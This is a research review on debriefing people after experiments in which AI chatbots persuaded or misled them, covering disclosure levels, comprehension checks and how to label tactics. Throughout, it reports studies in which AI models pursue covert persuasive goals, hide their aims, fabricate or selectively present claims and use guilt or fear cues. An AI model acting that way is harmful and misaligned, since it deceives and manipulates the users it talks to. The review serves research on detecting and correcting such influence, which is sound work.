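False claims about politics and health are closer to what a persuasive AI might say. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether the debriefs that university ethics boards usually require can undo the effects of such claims. These debriefs tend to come at the end of a survey and are often vague about what is true.

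Clayton and colleagues repeated two earlier misinformation studies, one on COVID-19 and one on elections, with 1,827 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to answer the main questions before a standard debrief, to answer them after it, or to see harmless material instead of misinformation. Compared with the group that saw harmless material, vaccine hesitancy in the COVID-19 study was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who answered before the debrief and 8.4 points higher among those who answered after it.

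The difference of 5.9 points between the two was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points (standard error 3.6), so the debrief may have had no effect or may have removed most of the harm. The evidence that some harm remained is stronger, because the interval for the 8.4 points left after the debrief runs from roughly 3 to 14 (standard error 2.9). The best single estimate is that 59% of the effect (8.4 / 14.3) survived.

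In the election study, the misinformation had no clear effect on the sample as a whole, so there was little for a debrief to undo. Among Republicans, the debrief failed on several measures. Standard debriefs worked more consistently in a separate study of 1,739 people, which used nonpolitical myths, such as that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

Clayton and colleagues then designed a fuller debrief. Immediately after the main questions, participants read a detailed correction in the style of a fact-check. They had to click a button affirming that they knew they had seen false information for research purposes. A specific statement appeared next to the button, such as "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab". In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, the fuller debrief improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a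 seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25, while the standard debrief had no discernible effect.

An effect of 1.25 standard deviations is very large, but the experiments can't show which part of the new debrief produced it. Moving the debrief earlier was probably not enough, since an early debrief worked only for Democrats in a separate experiment. The correction, the affirmation or both probably contributed, but the affirmation may have shown people which answer the researchers wanted. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether participants sincerely and lastingly changed their minds.

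### Debriefs that worked

Greene and Murphy (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Debriefing works*. They invented four news stories about COVID-19, including one that linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing personal data. Each participant read two stories and rated how true they were from 0 to 100. In the debrief, participants saw each false story again, with a statement that the researchers had made it up and a correct fact on the same subject. They also read about how easily false memories and beliefs form.

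A week later, 1,547 participants rated all four stories. The average rating for stories they had already seen was 18.9, down from 28.9 in the first session. Stories they were seeing for the first time averaged 22.1, so participants found the debunked stories slightly less believable than false stories they had never read. Greene and Murphy did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so they debriefed everyone. Some of the fall could therefore be due to the week's delay or a general suspicion of anything in the study.

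For most of the stories, the debrief also had little belief to correct, because fewer than 10% of participants had initially believed the ones about a vaccine, coffee or chilli peppers. About 28% had believed the contact-tracing story, and 22% still said they believed it at the end of the follow-up, after a second debrief. The figures for the other stories were between 5% and 7%. The debrief therefore succeeded on average but failed on the story that people had found most convincing.

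An earlier study, *Fool me twice* (2020), contacted 630 participants six months after a debrief about false political stories. Greene and Murphy report that these participants were less likely than newcomers to falsely remember the events in a story the study had shown them. But the participants could have forgotten the stories by then even without a debrief.

In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tried to give 123 adults a false childhood memory. They gave each person an invented account of getting lost in a shopping center at the age of five, which included real details from a relative, usually their mother. Over two video interviews, the researchers encouraged them to recall more. By the end, 17 people reported remembering the event and another 64 believed it had happened, together about two-thirds of the group.

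An interviewer then told each person, slowly and sympathetically, that the research team had made up the event, and explained why and how memory can go wrong. Immediately afterwards, 14% still remembered or believed the event, and three days later 12% of the 101 who replied still did. Some people may never have been very convinced, since 17% later said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. That would make the debrief look more effective than it was.

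Eight people said right after the debrief that they still believed the event had happened, and their reasons fit Anderson and colleagues' account. Four thought their relative was mistaken, and none thought the researchers were lying. Others found the story plausible in itself ("It's the type of thing that would have happened"). One said the event felt real because they had spent so long talking about it.

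### What explains the different results

The best-supported explanation is how specific the debrief was. In their second study, Greenspan and Loftus randomly assigned 439 students to different debriefs after a film of a theft. Two of the details they had planted were that a woman's jacket was red and that the thief took a camera. A typical debrief mentioned only that there had been misinformation. An enhanced debrief said more about how memory errors occur and reassured people that they are normal, but it named only the false detail about the stolen item. The table shows how many of those who had accepted a false detail still accepted it about eight days later:

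| False detail | No debrief | Typical debrief | Enhanced debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the jacket (not named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Item the thief stole (named only in the enhanced debrief) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

Each figure comes from only some of the roughly 70 people in a group, but the contrast is large. Students who read the enhanced debrief got the same general lesson about memory for both details, but it helped almost only with the detail that the debrief named. A debrief that explains why beliefs persist therefore still needs to identify the claim. The other studies are consistent with this. Greene and Murphy, Greene and colleagues, and Clayton and colleagues in their fuller debrief all identified the false material. So did the corrective conversation in Costello and colleagues' study, which brought average belief in the conspiracy theories below its starting level.

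Prior commitment probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker. Clayton and colleagues found that standard debriefs worked better for trivial myths than for political claims, but the two studies recruited people from different sources and used different material. Belief in the contact-tracing story persisted, which suggests that debriefs also work less well on claims that people find convincing. Beliefs that people are committed to can still be corrected, since Clayton and colleagues' fuller debrief worked on political claims.

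Vividness may make a false belief harder to remove too. In the shopping-center study, people who still held the memory or belief right after the debrief had earlier rated the memory as richer than others did (3.7 versus 2.7 out of 10, on a composite of features such as clarity and sound). Only 17 people kept it, so this estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a debrief could have more difficulty undoing a false belief from a long, personal conversation with an AI than one from a single headline.

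Delay is the least convincing of the proposed explanations. Debriefs appeared to succeed at follow-ups three days and a week later, but the typical debrief in Greenspan and Loftus's study failed after about the same time. In the shopping-center study, most of the false beliefs disappeared within minutes and did not return. False memories took longer to fade. The share of participants who had them fell from 14% before the debrief to 11% just after it and 6% three days later.

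Researchers also judged success differently. Clayton and colleagues compared debriefed participants with people who had never seen the misinformation, whereas Greene and colleagues compared people before and after the debrief. In a before-and-after comparison, the fall in vaccine hesitancy from 14.3 to 8.4 points could look like a partial success. Researchers may need to check feelings separately, because someone may understand that an insult was part of a study and still feel worse. In a dissertation, Miketta found that negative feedback affected participants' well-being for a day or longer despite a debrief.

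### Checking what people understood

Asking participants to confirm that they understood is not enough to show that they took in the debrief. All the women in Ross and colleagues' first experiment confirmed that they understood, but the false scores still influenced their estimates. Asking participants how much attention they paid is no better. Students in Greenspan and Loftus's second study reported paying about equal attention to all the debriefs, although one worked far better than the others for the stolen item.

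A better check asks for a fact that people could learn only from the debrief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 97.8% of participants who saw only a label identifying the chatbot as an AI correctly recalled it afterwards. But 29.5% of the control group, who saw no label, also remembered one. Almost everyone knew they had been talking to an AI, so the right answer was easy to guess. Similarly, asking Marta which side the heat pump chatbot argued for would mostly test whether she remembered the conversation. The check should ask her who operated the chatbot and what the operator wanted.

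To allow for guessing, researchers can ask the same question of some people who have not yet had the debrief. If a fraction g of them answer correctly, and a fraction c of debriefed participants do, the share who learned the answer from the debrief or already knew it is roughly:

share who know = (c − g) / (1 − g)

If 90% of people answer correctly after the debrief and 40% answer correctly without it, the share is (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 83%. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess equally well in both groups.

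A participant can pass this check and still treat the debrief as irrelevant, as the firefighter students did. So a second question should test whether they see what the debrief implies, such as "What would the chatbot have told you if gas had been cheaper for your home?" Someone who has understood the operator's instructions will answer that the chatbot would still have recommended a heat pump. This question prompts the reasoning it tests, so every participant should get it at the same point in the survey.

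The third question should be whether participants believe the debrief. Greenspan and Loftus note that people who have just learned of one deception may suspect that the debrief is another. Those who still accept the belief should then explain why in their own words. Greene and Murphy distinguish between remembering something and believing it. At the end of their study, 20% of participants said that they remembered the chilli pepper story but didn't believe it, while 5% believed it. So a participant who can repeat the chatbot's 3.5 figure may not accept it.

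Together, the answers separate people who would otherwise all count as accepting the belief:

| Understands the debrief | Believes the debrief | Reason for keeping the belief | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not known | Any | Did not take in the debrief |
| Yes | No | Any | Rejected the debrief, so this is not acceptance in light of it |
| Yes | Yes | A claim or explanation that arose in the conversation | May be belief perseverance |
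| Yes | Yes | Something they knew before or have since checked | Understood and still accepts |

Marta's reason about her insulation is hard to classify because she knew about the insulation before the conversation but used it as a reason only afterwards. If the transcript shows that the chatbot raised the subject, or that she first mentioned insulation in reply to its claim, the researcher should classify her answer as possible perseverance. Asking her for the best opposing reason would show whether she has since considered both sides.

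Participants who fail a check should see the debrief again and get another chance to answer, but the researcher should keep their first answers. Suppose 15 of 100 participants never pass the check. If 60 of the 100 accept the belief, including 12 of those 15, the acceptance rate is 60% for the whole sample and 48 out of 85, or 56%, for those who passed. The results should include both figures, because people who read a debrief carelessly may also have read the AI's arguments carelessly, and leaving them out changes who the result describes.

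## Deciding what to reveal about the goal, the stance and false claims

Researchers decide how much a debrief reveals, and their choice determines what the next rating measures. They might mention only that the speaker was an AI, or they might rebut everything it got wrong. If they reveal little, a participant can understand the whole debrief and still learn little from it.

### Five levels of disclosure

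The table lists what researchers can reveal about the heat pump conversation, from the least informative fact to the most.

| Fact | Sample sentence | Reason to revise the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker was an AI | "You were talking to an AI chatbot, which has never paid a heating bill." | Nothing it said came from personal experience. |
| It aimed to persuade | "The chatbot had instructions to make you more confident that a heat pump would be cheaper." | It selected its arguments, so hearing none for gas doesn't mean there are none. |
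| Whom it served | "A company that sells heat pumps wrote those instructions." | It would have recommended a heat pump whether or not you would save money. |
| Its stance was random | "A computer picked the chatbot's side at random. Half of the participants heard that gas would be cheaper." | Nobody picked this side because they thought it was true. |
| Which statements were false | "The chatbot made up the figure of 3.5 units of heat per unit of electricity." | The belief loses that particular support. |

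The sentence about the company fits the original example, and the one about random assignment fits an experiment. In an experiment, the truthful answer to "whom did it serve?" is usually that the research team wrote the instructions and no company paid for them.

Telling people that they talked to an AI rarely gives them new information. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked with, at least 98% of every group said an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no label. Attitudes moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it, and a statistical test ruled out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Telling people matters more if the chatbot posed as a person, such as a neighbor whose bills went down.

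The evidence on revealing the aim is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, 132 participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among people who had not been told. After adjustment for starting belief, the difference was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure cut persuasion by about half, but it told participants much more than the aim. Their card combined the AI label with the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions and a statement that it had orders to hide its goal. Participants saw all of this together, so the experiment can't show which part reduced persuasion.

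The topics may also explain some of the difference. Facts can settle whether a conspiracy happened more easily than whether a policy is good, so people discussing conspiracies may have had less reason to care who presented the facts. When *Just the Facts* told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Removing the facts weakened persuasion far more than revealing the aim did. Both studies disclosed the aim before the conversation, but if the same holds afterwards, people persuaded by facts will change their beliefs little when they learn that the AI wanted to persuade them.

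It is less clear how naming an interested party affects people. All of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants heard that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so their experiment can't show how much difference knowing this made.

Random assignment gives the clearest reason to ignore which side the AI took. A computer's random pick is no evidence that heat pumps save money, whereas a company's decision to sell them might be weak evidence. How convincing the case was is informative only if the AI argues better for true conclusions than for false ones. If the chatbot convinces 60% of the householders for whom a heat pump would be cheaper and 50% of the others, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which should raise a rating of 40% to 44%. A householder who went from 40% to 73% because of the chatbot's case alone should therefore go most of the way back to 40%.

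People may not work this out for themselves. The firefighter students learned that the researchers had picked the direction of the evidence at random, but they still kept much of their belief. The debrief could therefore add: "If the computer had picked the other side, you might now be just as confident that gas is cheaper."

Researchers also need to check that each sentence of the debrief is true of the participant's conversation. In the study where Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. A standard debrief saying that the AI had persuaded participants to believe the theory would have misinformed these people and might have led them to revise their beliefs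 in the wrong direction.

### When a correction becomes a second argument

The first four levels concern the source of the claims. They give people reasons to trust the AI less but no new evidence about heating costs. Naming false statements can go further, depending on the wording. Hanna, who took the 3.5 figure from the chatbot, could hear any of these sentences:

- "The chatbot made up the figure." She has lost her reason for moving from 40% to 73%, so she should go back to 40%.
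- "The figure is wrong." She now knows that the true figure isn't 3.5, but it could be higher or lower. Her costs would be equal at 3.25 units of heat per unit of electricity, so a heat pump could still be cheaper.
- "The true figure for your house is 3." A heat pump would cost her £867 a year, £67 more than gas, so she should go well below 40%.

If Hanna hears the last sentence and drops to 10%, her retained share is (10 − 40) / (73 − 40), or −0.91. She is responding to new evidence, which would also have lowered the rating of a neighbor who had never used the chatbot, but her score could be misread as a strong rejection of the chatbot's influence. We can no longer tell from her answer whether she would have kept the belief after learning only how she came by it.

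New arguments can change beliefs much more than a bare statement that something is false. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking with an AI that fact-checked a participant's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect.

Using a neutral tone or replacing the conversation with a written text doesn't prevent this. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to inform people rather than persuade them reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as the openly argumentative version. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. A careful written fact-check at the end of a study could therefore be almost as persuasive as another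 chatbot.

Researchers still owe participants a correction, but they can reveal the source and ask the endorsement questions first. After correcting the content, they would ask for one more belief rating. The endorsement answers show what people accept once they know how the AI influenced them, and the final rating shows whether they leave the study misinformed.

This order works less well when the conclusion is false, as with chemtrails. If researchers announce that the theory is false and then ask whether people still accept it, they are mostly asking whether people believe the announcement. They can delay the announcement until after the endorsement questions, but participants may then hold a false belief for a few more minutes. Clayton and colleagues' fuller debrief, in which participants affirmed a specific correction, fits better at the end of this sequence than in the middle.

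A list of false statements will also miss some of what misled people. Costello and colleagues found that the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 13.4 points in the first study and 9.7 in the second. They use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. The heat pump chatbot did this when it described three families who had saved money and left out seven who hadn't. Researchers can address this with a fact about the source, such as "The chatbot had instructions to mention only families who saved money", or with new evidence about heat pumps, such as "Seven of the ten families pay more than before".

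### The corrective conversation in Costello and colleagues' study

Costello and colleagues' research, which involved 3,996 people in four studies, used a debrief that covered the study's goal, the AI's stance and its false claims. Participants whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory received this debrief in two stages after their second rating. They read that the study was about AI persuasion and that the AI might have given them false or misleading information. They also had to confirm that they understood some of its statements were false, and were told they would now get accurate information.

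They then talked to another AI. It had the full transcript of the first conversation, along with the first AI's instructions, and was told to correct each false claim with verifiable facts "in as much detail as possible". Participants could send up to ten messages or leave after one. After that, they rated the theory a third time:

| Average for participants whose AI argued for the theory | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: ordinary GPT-4o |
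|---|---|---|
| Change during the conversation | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change during the debrief | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final rating compared with the first | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Retained share | −0.43 | −0.27 |

The changes don't add up exactly because they come from different statistical estimates. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported changes of −17.7 and −14.6 during the debrief, with almost the same final positions.

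As a way of protecting participants, the debrief worked well. As a measure of endorsement, however, the third rating is hard to interpret, because very different explanations produce the same fall. Here are three invented ways to divide up the 19.2 points in Study 1:

| Fall due to the disclosure | Fall due to the rebuttal | Fall due to demand effects | Share of the shift left after disclosure alone |
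|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 19.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.71 |

In the first row, participants gave up the whole shift as soon as they learned that the AI had misled them. In the second row, learning this made no difference, and they gave up the shift only because another AI argued with them. The two cases would lead to opposite conclusions about whether people accept the first AI's influence, even though the three ratings would be identical.

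Demand effects are plausible because the written text made the preferred answer fairly obvious. People who have just confirmed that an AI told them falsehoods, and then read a rebuttal, can guess which way the researchers hope they will move the slider. Some participants may have moved it further than their belief changed.

The rebuttal probably contributed to the drop in belief. If participants had only stopped trusting the first AI, their belief should have returned to about where it began, but it ended lower. They were also willing to believe an AI again minutes after learning that one had misled them. In Study 1, the rebuttals came from the same modified model, with different instructions. Participants' final view was more accurate, but it could depend on a chatbot's claims as much as the view it replaced.

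The debrief may also not have removed all of the first conversation's effect. In Study 1, belief fell by 12.1 points among people whose AI argued against the theory from the start. The misled participants later heard an AI argue against it too, but their belief ended only 5.8 points below its starting level. The difference between the groups was about 6 points in Study 1 and about 10 in Study 2. Some of the original persuasion may have survived, or the corrective conversation may have been less persuasive, for example because it could end after one message. The two conversations had different instructions, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

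In the first three studies, only the misled participants had a debrief conversation and a third rating, so these studies can't show how much the belief would have faded without the debrief. The fourth study gave both groups the corrective conversation and the third rating. But it also had no group that skipped the original persuasion, and everyone still got the disclosure and the rebuttal together.

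### Groups that would separate the effects

To separate disclosure from rebuttal, researchers can mislead four randomly assigned groups in the same way and vary only what happens before the third rating. These results are invented:

| Between the second and third ratings | Third rating compared with the first |
|---|---|
| A conversation on an unrelated topic | +12 |
| Written disclosure about the source, then the unrelated conversation | +7 |
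| An AI's case against the theory, with no mention of the first AI's instructions | −1 |
| Written disclosure, then the AI's case against the theory | −6 |

Disclosure lowers belief by 5 points here, whether or not a rebuttal follows, and the rebuttal lowers it by 13. Disclosure alone leaves 7 of the 12 points that would otherwise have remained, so the retained share is 0.58. A researcher who ran only the last group would have seen a negative retained share and might have concluded that informed people completely reject the AI's influence. Participants in every group should get the full debrief and correction before leaving.

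A fifth group should first talk about something unrelated and then hear the same case against the theory. If this group also ends 6 points below its first rating, the last group in the table has ended where it would have if nobody had misled it. *Just the Facts* used conversations about topics like cats and dogs for a similar purpose. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by only 1.4 points after those conversations, so rating a theory twice had little effect.

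Demand effects need a different comparison, because the disclosure itself may hint at the answer researchers want. One option is to give the same disclosure about the source to people whose AI argued against the theory. Suppose the first conversation moved one group up by 12 points and the other down by 12. After learning that a computer had picked the AI's side at random, the first group falls by 9 points and the second rises by 3. If both groups were only discounting what the AI had told them, they should have moved back towards their starting points by similar amounts. The average movement back is (9 + 3) / 2, or 6 points. Both groups ended 3 points lower than if each had moved back by 6, as would happen if people guessed that researchers want them to reject conspiracy theories.

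This calculation assumes that people discount arguments for and against a theory equally. The 3 points could also have another cause, such as participants thinking the theory over and finding it weak. A more direct test is to give some participants the same disclosure with a hint that the researchers expect people to keep their new view. If they give higher ratings than people who got no hint, the answers depend partly on what participants think the researchers want.

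These comparisons need large groups. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* had 127 to 164 participants in each variant and 333 in the main group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. A study of that size could easily miss the 5-point effect of disclosure in the example. The second experiment compared groups of 364 and 336 participants and could detect a difference of about 4.6 points.

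Researchers who can't recruit so many people can add a belief rating between the written disclosure and the rebuttal. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), interviewers similarly revealed the conversational strategies of a humanlike chatbot called Day in stages before the full debrief. They did this to record what participants had thought before the explanation changed their accounts.

Staged disclosure shows how each person responds as they learn more, but the order can affect their answers. Someone who says they still accept their view after hearing about the AI's aim may want to appear consistent when they then hear about the random assignment. Time could also explain part of any change, as with the halfway disclosure in Wei and colleagues' experiment. A small group that gives the extra rating without having read the disclosure would show how much of the change comes from time and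 repeated questions.

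## Debriefing people about tactics the AI chose for itself

A researcher can copy an AI's goal and assigned stance from its instructions, but those instructions often don't mention tactics. In the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, AI models had instructions to steer people towards sponsored books and to "think carefully about persuasive strategies that work well". The models chose the strategies themselves, so someone had to find out which ones they had used before anyone could tell the shoppers.

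Even when an AI's instructions list tactics, the ones it uses may differ. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, about two-thirds of whom talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Another had the covert goal but no instructions to use those cues, and was told not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight such cues, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. A debrief copied from the instructions would have described tactics that most of the first version's replies didn't contain, and left out those the second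 version used without being told to.

### How training for persuasion creates tactics

A model can also pick up tactics from a procedure that rewards only the result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested two such procedures as part of three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. The more successful one worked like this:

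1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o discussed political issues with people who rated their opinions before and after.
2. With these they trained a reward model, a second version of GPT-4o that predicts how far a reply will move the person's opinion.
3. Each time a participant wrote a message, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

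No step in this selection specifies a tactic. With two sizes of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, the selection added 2.32 points to a baseline opinion shift of 7.3. It also added 1.15 factual claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, although nobody had asked for either change.

A researcher can't infer such side effects from the goal alone. When Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained the Llama models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, persuasion rose by 0.26 points, which was not significant, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points. A company's own training can have larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI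 changed between the two.

Telling participants that the AI's falsehoods persuaded them would go against the evidence. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information made more of its claims inaccurate without making it significantly more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.30 points with each additional claim. They conclude that the inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

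Manipulative cues are also only loosely related to persuasion. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between a version of the AI that used cues in 30.3% of its replies and one that used them in 8.8%. So a debrief can report that the AI used a tactic, but it shouldn't claim that the tactic changed the person's mind.

### Recovering the tactics

The most direct record of the AI's tactics is a plan it writes before each reply. The DISARM agent reasoned about the participant's latest message, committed to at most one of 17 tactics, and then wrote its reply. The labels on its replies came from this plan. Smith and colleagues chose this design to keep a detector's mistakes from affecting their test of disclosure. They had also tried labeling the text itself, with poor results. Two of them independently labeled 100 replies and agreed with a kappa of .352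 to .486. An AI classifier agreed with them with a kappa of only .010 to .106.

Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find flattery in 30 of 100 replies. If they had picked their 30 at random, they would both mark about 9 replies and both leave about 49 unmarked, so chance agreement is 58%. If they actually agree on 76 replies, kappa is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.43, which is near the middle of the range for the two DISARM coders. Each coder then marks only 18 of the 30 replies that the other marks. If a classifier also marks 30 replies and agrees with a coder on 60 of the 100, kappa is 0.05. The classifier finds only 10 of the coder's 30 replies, about one more than it would find by guessing.

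A logged plan avoids this problem but has its own weaknesses. It records the tactic the AI planned to use, which the reply may not carry out. If each plan can name only one tactic, any second tactic goes unrecorded. Asking for a plan can also change the conversation, because the AI must pick from 17 tactics instead of choosing freely. In DISARM's preliminary study, none of the 12 participants rejected a label outright, and several said the labels matched what they had sensed. This is weak evidence that the labels were accurate, because people who read that a reply contains emotional pressure may well find some in it.

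A plan also explains less when a reward model picks among drafts. It may show why the AI wrote a draft, but not why the participant saw that draft instead of the other 11. Researchers who use this kind of selection should save the rejected drafts. If the chosen replies contain more claims or more flattery than the rejected ones, the selection favored those features.

Human coding can work much better than it did for DISARM. In the shopping study, two researchers read samples of conversations, wrote down whatever the models were doing, compared notes and repeated this until their categories were stable. They then labeled 75 new book descriptions with an average kappa of .87. Their task was probably easier because each item was a single description they could check against the catalog. Careful preparation may also have helped. Smith and colleagues tried out a set of categories and revised it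 together, then three of them labeled what users had written and reached .82 on a similar measure.

Automatic classification did better in the shopping study too. Three leading AI models applied the researchers' written definitions and examples to 1,207 conversations, and a label counted only if all three assigned it. The resulting labels agreed with the human consensus with a kappa of .88. DISARM's failed classifier therefore doesn't rule out the approach, but it shows that researchers must test a classifier on their own kind of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues used theirs only for public policy, the one subject on which they had checked it against human labels.

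Automatic labels can also be accurate on average but less accurate for a particular tactic. In the shopping study's test, about a quarter of the automatic labels for active hedging (adding caveats that put people off a book) did not match the human consensus. Some of these may have been borderline cases, since the consensus included only labels that both humans agreed on.

The remaining option is to ask the AI what it did. During the conversation, it may be under instructions to answer falsely. Most of the persuading models in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* were told never to disclose that they were using persuasion. A researcher can remove that instruction afterwards and show the model the transcript, but the model then has to infer its tactics from the text, like any other classifier. Even if its answer sounds like a confession, it needs the same checking against human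 labels.

### When no sentence is false

The shopping researchers ended up with eleven strategies:

| Strategy | What the model did | Effect on the book |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Used superlatives or emotional language | Promotes it |
| Personalization | Tied the book to tastes the shopper had mentioned | Promotes it |
| Social proof | Gave its popularity as a reason to read it | Promotes it |
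| Embellishment | Made claims about its good reception that the catalog couldn't confirm | Promotes it |
| Hard fabrication | Made false claims in its favor, such as a higher rating | Promotes it |
| Sponsorship legitimization | Presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality | Promotes it |
| Active hedging | Added caveats or warnings | Plays it down |
| Understated description | Described it in flat, minimal terms | Plays it down |
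| Negative contrast | Compared it unfavorably with another recommended book | Plays it down |
| Negative embellishment | Made claims about dissatisfied readers that the catalog couldn't confirm | Plays it down |
| Negative fabrication | Made false claims against it | Plays it down |

When the models were free to persuade as they liked, they used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored books. They rarely fabricated claims outright. They actively hedged 55 points more often for unsponsored books, and described them in understated terms 42 points more often.

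Playing down the alternatives predicted shoppers' choices best. When a model hedged about every other book but never about the sponsored one, shoppers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for understated description and 11.8 for personalization, and no other strategy had a significant association. Superlatives may have mattered too, but the models used them so consistently that the analysis had little variation with which to test their effect. Because the models chose their own strategies, these associations don't prove that the strategies changed shoppers' choices. For example, a model might have hedged more about the other books when a shopper was already leaning towards the sponsored one.

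Understated description is hard to disclose because it may involve no false sentence. One of the researchers' examples is "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", which may be accurate. It works against the book only because another book on the same screen gets several sentences of praise, so highlighting the flat description by itself would puzzle the reader.

A debrief can show the imbalance by comparing the lengths of the descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others. Participants can verify a word count, and coders don't have to argue about it. For the heat pump conversation, the debrief might say, "The chatbot wrote 240 words about heat pumps and 15 about replacing your gas boiler." Length alone doesn't prove bias, since a person who asks about heat pumps should hear more about them. The comparison is more convincing if the debrief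 also lists what the chatbot could have said about the boiler.

Small changes to an AI's instructions can make such a description out of date. When the researchers told the models to persuade without arousing suspicion, the gap in understated description shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personalization from 65 to 33. Active hedging fell less, from 55 to 38. A debrief based on pilot conversations may therefore describe tactics that the final version of the AI seldom uses.

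### How wrong labels distort the ratings

Suppose 1,000 people each talk with a chatbot, and the debrief discusses one reply from each conversation. The chatbot used guilt in 30% of these replies. A classifier catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply used guilt | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Reply did not use guilt | 105 | 595 | 700 |
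| Total | 315 | 685 | 1,000 |

Of the 315 flags, 105 (one in three) are wrong. The classifier isn't unusually bad, since its kappa against the true labels is 0.54, higher than the agreement between the two human coders on DISARM's replies. So many flags are wrong because there are more than twice as many replies without the tactic as with it.

The 315 people with a flagged reply now read that the chatbot tried to make them feel guilty, and say whether its method was acceptable. Suppose 63 of the 210 people who really experienced this (30%) accept the method. The other 105 reread a harmless reply, and 84 of them see nothing wrong with it. The study would report that 47% of people (147 of 315) accept the use of guilt, when the true figure is 30%.

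The error is harder to spot if people trust the label. If the 105 judge the method as the others do, the study reports the correct 30%, but about 74 people have condemned the chatbot for something it didn't do. Some may give up a belief they reached through a sound argument. Others may notice the mistake and stop believing the rest of the debrief, including the parts that are true. The 90 people whose chatbot did use guilt are never told about it, and if they accept the method, the study wrongly counts them as informed.

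Researchers can correct the total for these errors:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (0.315 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15), or 0.30. The formula estimates how often the chatbot used guilt, but it can't be used to debrief individuals because it doesn't show which 105 people were flagged by mistake.

Labeling whole conversations makes false accusations more likely. If a chatbot sends eight replies and none of them uses guilt, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%, assuming the errors are independent. Having a person check every flag before participants see it would help a lot. If the checker removes 80% of the false flags and keeps all the correct ones, 21 of the remaining 231 flags (9%) are wrong. Requiring several classifiers to agree, as in the shopping study, also reduces false flags but can miss more real cases.

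The debrief should also show participants the reply and ask whether they think the label fits. Researchers can use the answers to identify people who are judging a method they don't believe the AI used. The answers don't establish whether the label is correct, because people often miss this kind of influence. When the shopping models were free to persuade however they chose, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias.

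### Four ways to tell people

Researchers can describe self-chosen tactics in at least four ways, shown here for the heat pump conversation:

| Debrief | Example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | "For each of your messages, the system drafted 12 replies and sent the one most likely to change your mind." | What the chatbot did in this conversation |
| List of tactics | "The chatbot may have flattered you, made you feel guilty or played down gas boilers." | Which of these happened to this person |
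| Own transcript with notes | Beside a reply: "Here the chatbot suggests that keeping your boiler would let your children down." | Whether each note is right |
| Neutral answer for comparison | A balanced reply to the householder's first question | Whether a later change of mind is due to the disclosure or to new facts |

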